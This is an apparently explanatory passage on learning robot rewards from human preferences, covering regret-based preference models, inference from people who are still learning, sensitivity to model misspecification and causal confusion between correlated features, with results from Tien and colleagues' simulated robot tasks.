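Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van after learning what each event would cost or earn. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person actually gave. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

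With about 180 or more answers, both models led to near-optimal behaviour. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, and without them that model led to worse behaviour than choosing actions at random.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by total reward. In the coffee example, the robot would learn a reward of 0 for each step towards the person and −2 for each step away. This is the original reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential, so the best path stays the same. Skalse and colleagues' results on shaping suggest that the learned reward could still fail in an environment that works differently.

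Using the regret model avoids this misreading, but the robot then has to estimate optimal behaviour repeatedly while it learns. People also have to recognise good decisions when they see them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to influence people to answer the way the model assumes. That lets designers keep a simple model, but they would need to check that people changed how they judged the clips.

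### When the person is still learning

People new to a robot arm improve with practice, so their early demonstrations may be misleading. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from a learner's actions without seeing the learner's rewards.

The first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, but generally can't learn how good the other actions are. Someone who takes (1,1) from the start might value only that path or like all four equally, and more observations of (1,1) would not show which.

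The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann choice rule, using estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. The learner still chooses worse options some of the time, so the observer can infer the rewards from how often they choose each option, as with other noisy answers. Early mistakes distort these frequencies, but more data of the same kind eventually corrects the error. This requires that the observer knows β and that the learner never stops trying the other options.

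Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover a learner's current beliefs about the rewards, rather than the true rewards. In their example, a gambler choosing between slot machines makes informative choices while still trying several machines. Once the gambler settles on one, many different beliefs would produce almost the same behaviour, and small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred beliefs.

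Petriconi and colleagues also cite a result by Guo and colleagues on the error in inferring the machines' true average payouts. For a gambler who learns efficiently, the lower limit on that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 lowers it by only about 29%.

Early choices therefore reveal more about how a person ranks the options, but the ranking may rest on false beliefs. The person has better beliefs when making later choices, but these reveal little beyond their favourite. To learn how they rank the other options, the robot could ask them to compare two they no longer choose, as long as they tried both enough to have an informed opinion.

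### How much error the inference can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a reward that is more than slightly wrong.

They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that don't affect behaviour, including potential shaping and scale. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At the roomy desk, A and C are 0.71 apart, and A and B are 0.38 apart. A model of the person is robust to a particular error if the person never behaves in a way the model rules out, and every reward that could be inferred with it from the resulting behaviour is within a chosen distance of the true one.

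Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. For example, if a person chooses (1,0) over (0,1) 50.5% of the time, a robot with a β of 1 infers that speed is worth 0.02 more than laptop distance. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.5%, the robot infers that distance is worth 0.02 more. This reversal does little harm if the person barely cares, but the choices might also be close to even because the person is tired or finds the controls confusing. The person could then care strongly about the preference that was reversed.

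In the theory, a guarantee must hold for every possible reward, so a few bad cases are enough to break it. Typical results may be better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. So improving the model is still worthwhile, even though no realistic model of a person will be perfect.

### Features that change together

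A robot can also learn the wrong reward even when its model of the person is right and every answer is correct. Suppose every path that avoids the laptop also passes over the left side of the desk. A reward for staying left and a reward for avoiding the laptop then explain the answers equally well. If someone moves the laptop to the left, the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 324 trajectories for each task by mixing an expert's actions with different amounts of random noise. They then labelled all 52,326 pairs using the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a robot on that reward.

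| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failed behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

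More data of the same kind helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with 52,326. In the scratching task, success only rose from zero to 1.3%. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the true reward depended on the misleading input. In another feeding test, hiding information about the food lowered success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

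Mistakes in the answers made the problem worse. Performance dropped sharply when simulated people mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, even though the learned reward still predicted new answers well.

Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made it perform worse, and asking for new comparisons as it learned did not solve the problem, even after 50 rounds. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, continued comparisons prevented lasting failures of this kind.

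*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on it can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. A few levels with the coin elsewhere could correct this, but more levels with the coin on the right would not. Similarly, the cup robot needs a comparison in which one path stays left and the other avoids the laptop. The robot could also ask which of the two features matters.

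### When more of the same data helps

More data of the same kind can fix an error only if the right reward eventually explains the data better than the wrong ones do.

| Source of error | Effect of more data of the same kind | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes, with β roughly right | Corrects the error | Easier questions |
| β much too high | Can make the robot certain of the wrong reward | Estimating β from repeated questions or known rewards |
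| Wrong set of options | Usually strengthens the error | Comparisons, or asking what the person could have done |
| Judging by regret instead of total reward | Does not correct the model | A regret model, or clearer instructions |
| A person who is still learning | Helps if they keep trying other options | Comparisons of options they no longer choose |
| Features that change together | Helps only if some examples separate them | New environments, or feature questions |

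Testing the learned reward on more answers of the same kind can miss these errors. Someone who judges by regret in the training questions will probably do so in the test questions too, and correlated features will still be correlated. This is how Tien and colleagues could find 96.6% accuracy but a 10% success rate in the same task.

Watching the robot act on what it has learned is a better test. A person can see that a spinning arm is not reaching its target without knowing which feature caused the problem. But the test has to include situations like the cluttered desk, where the possible rewards lead to different behaviour.
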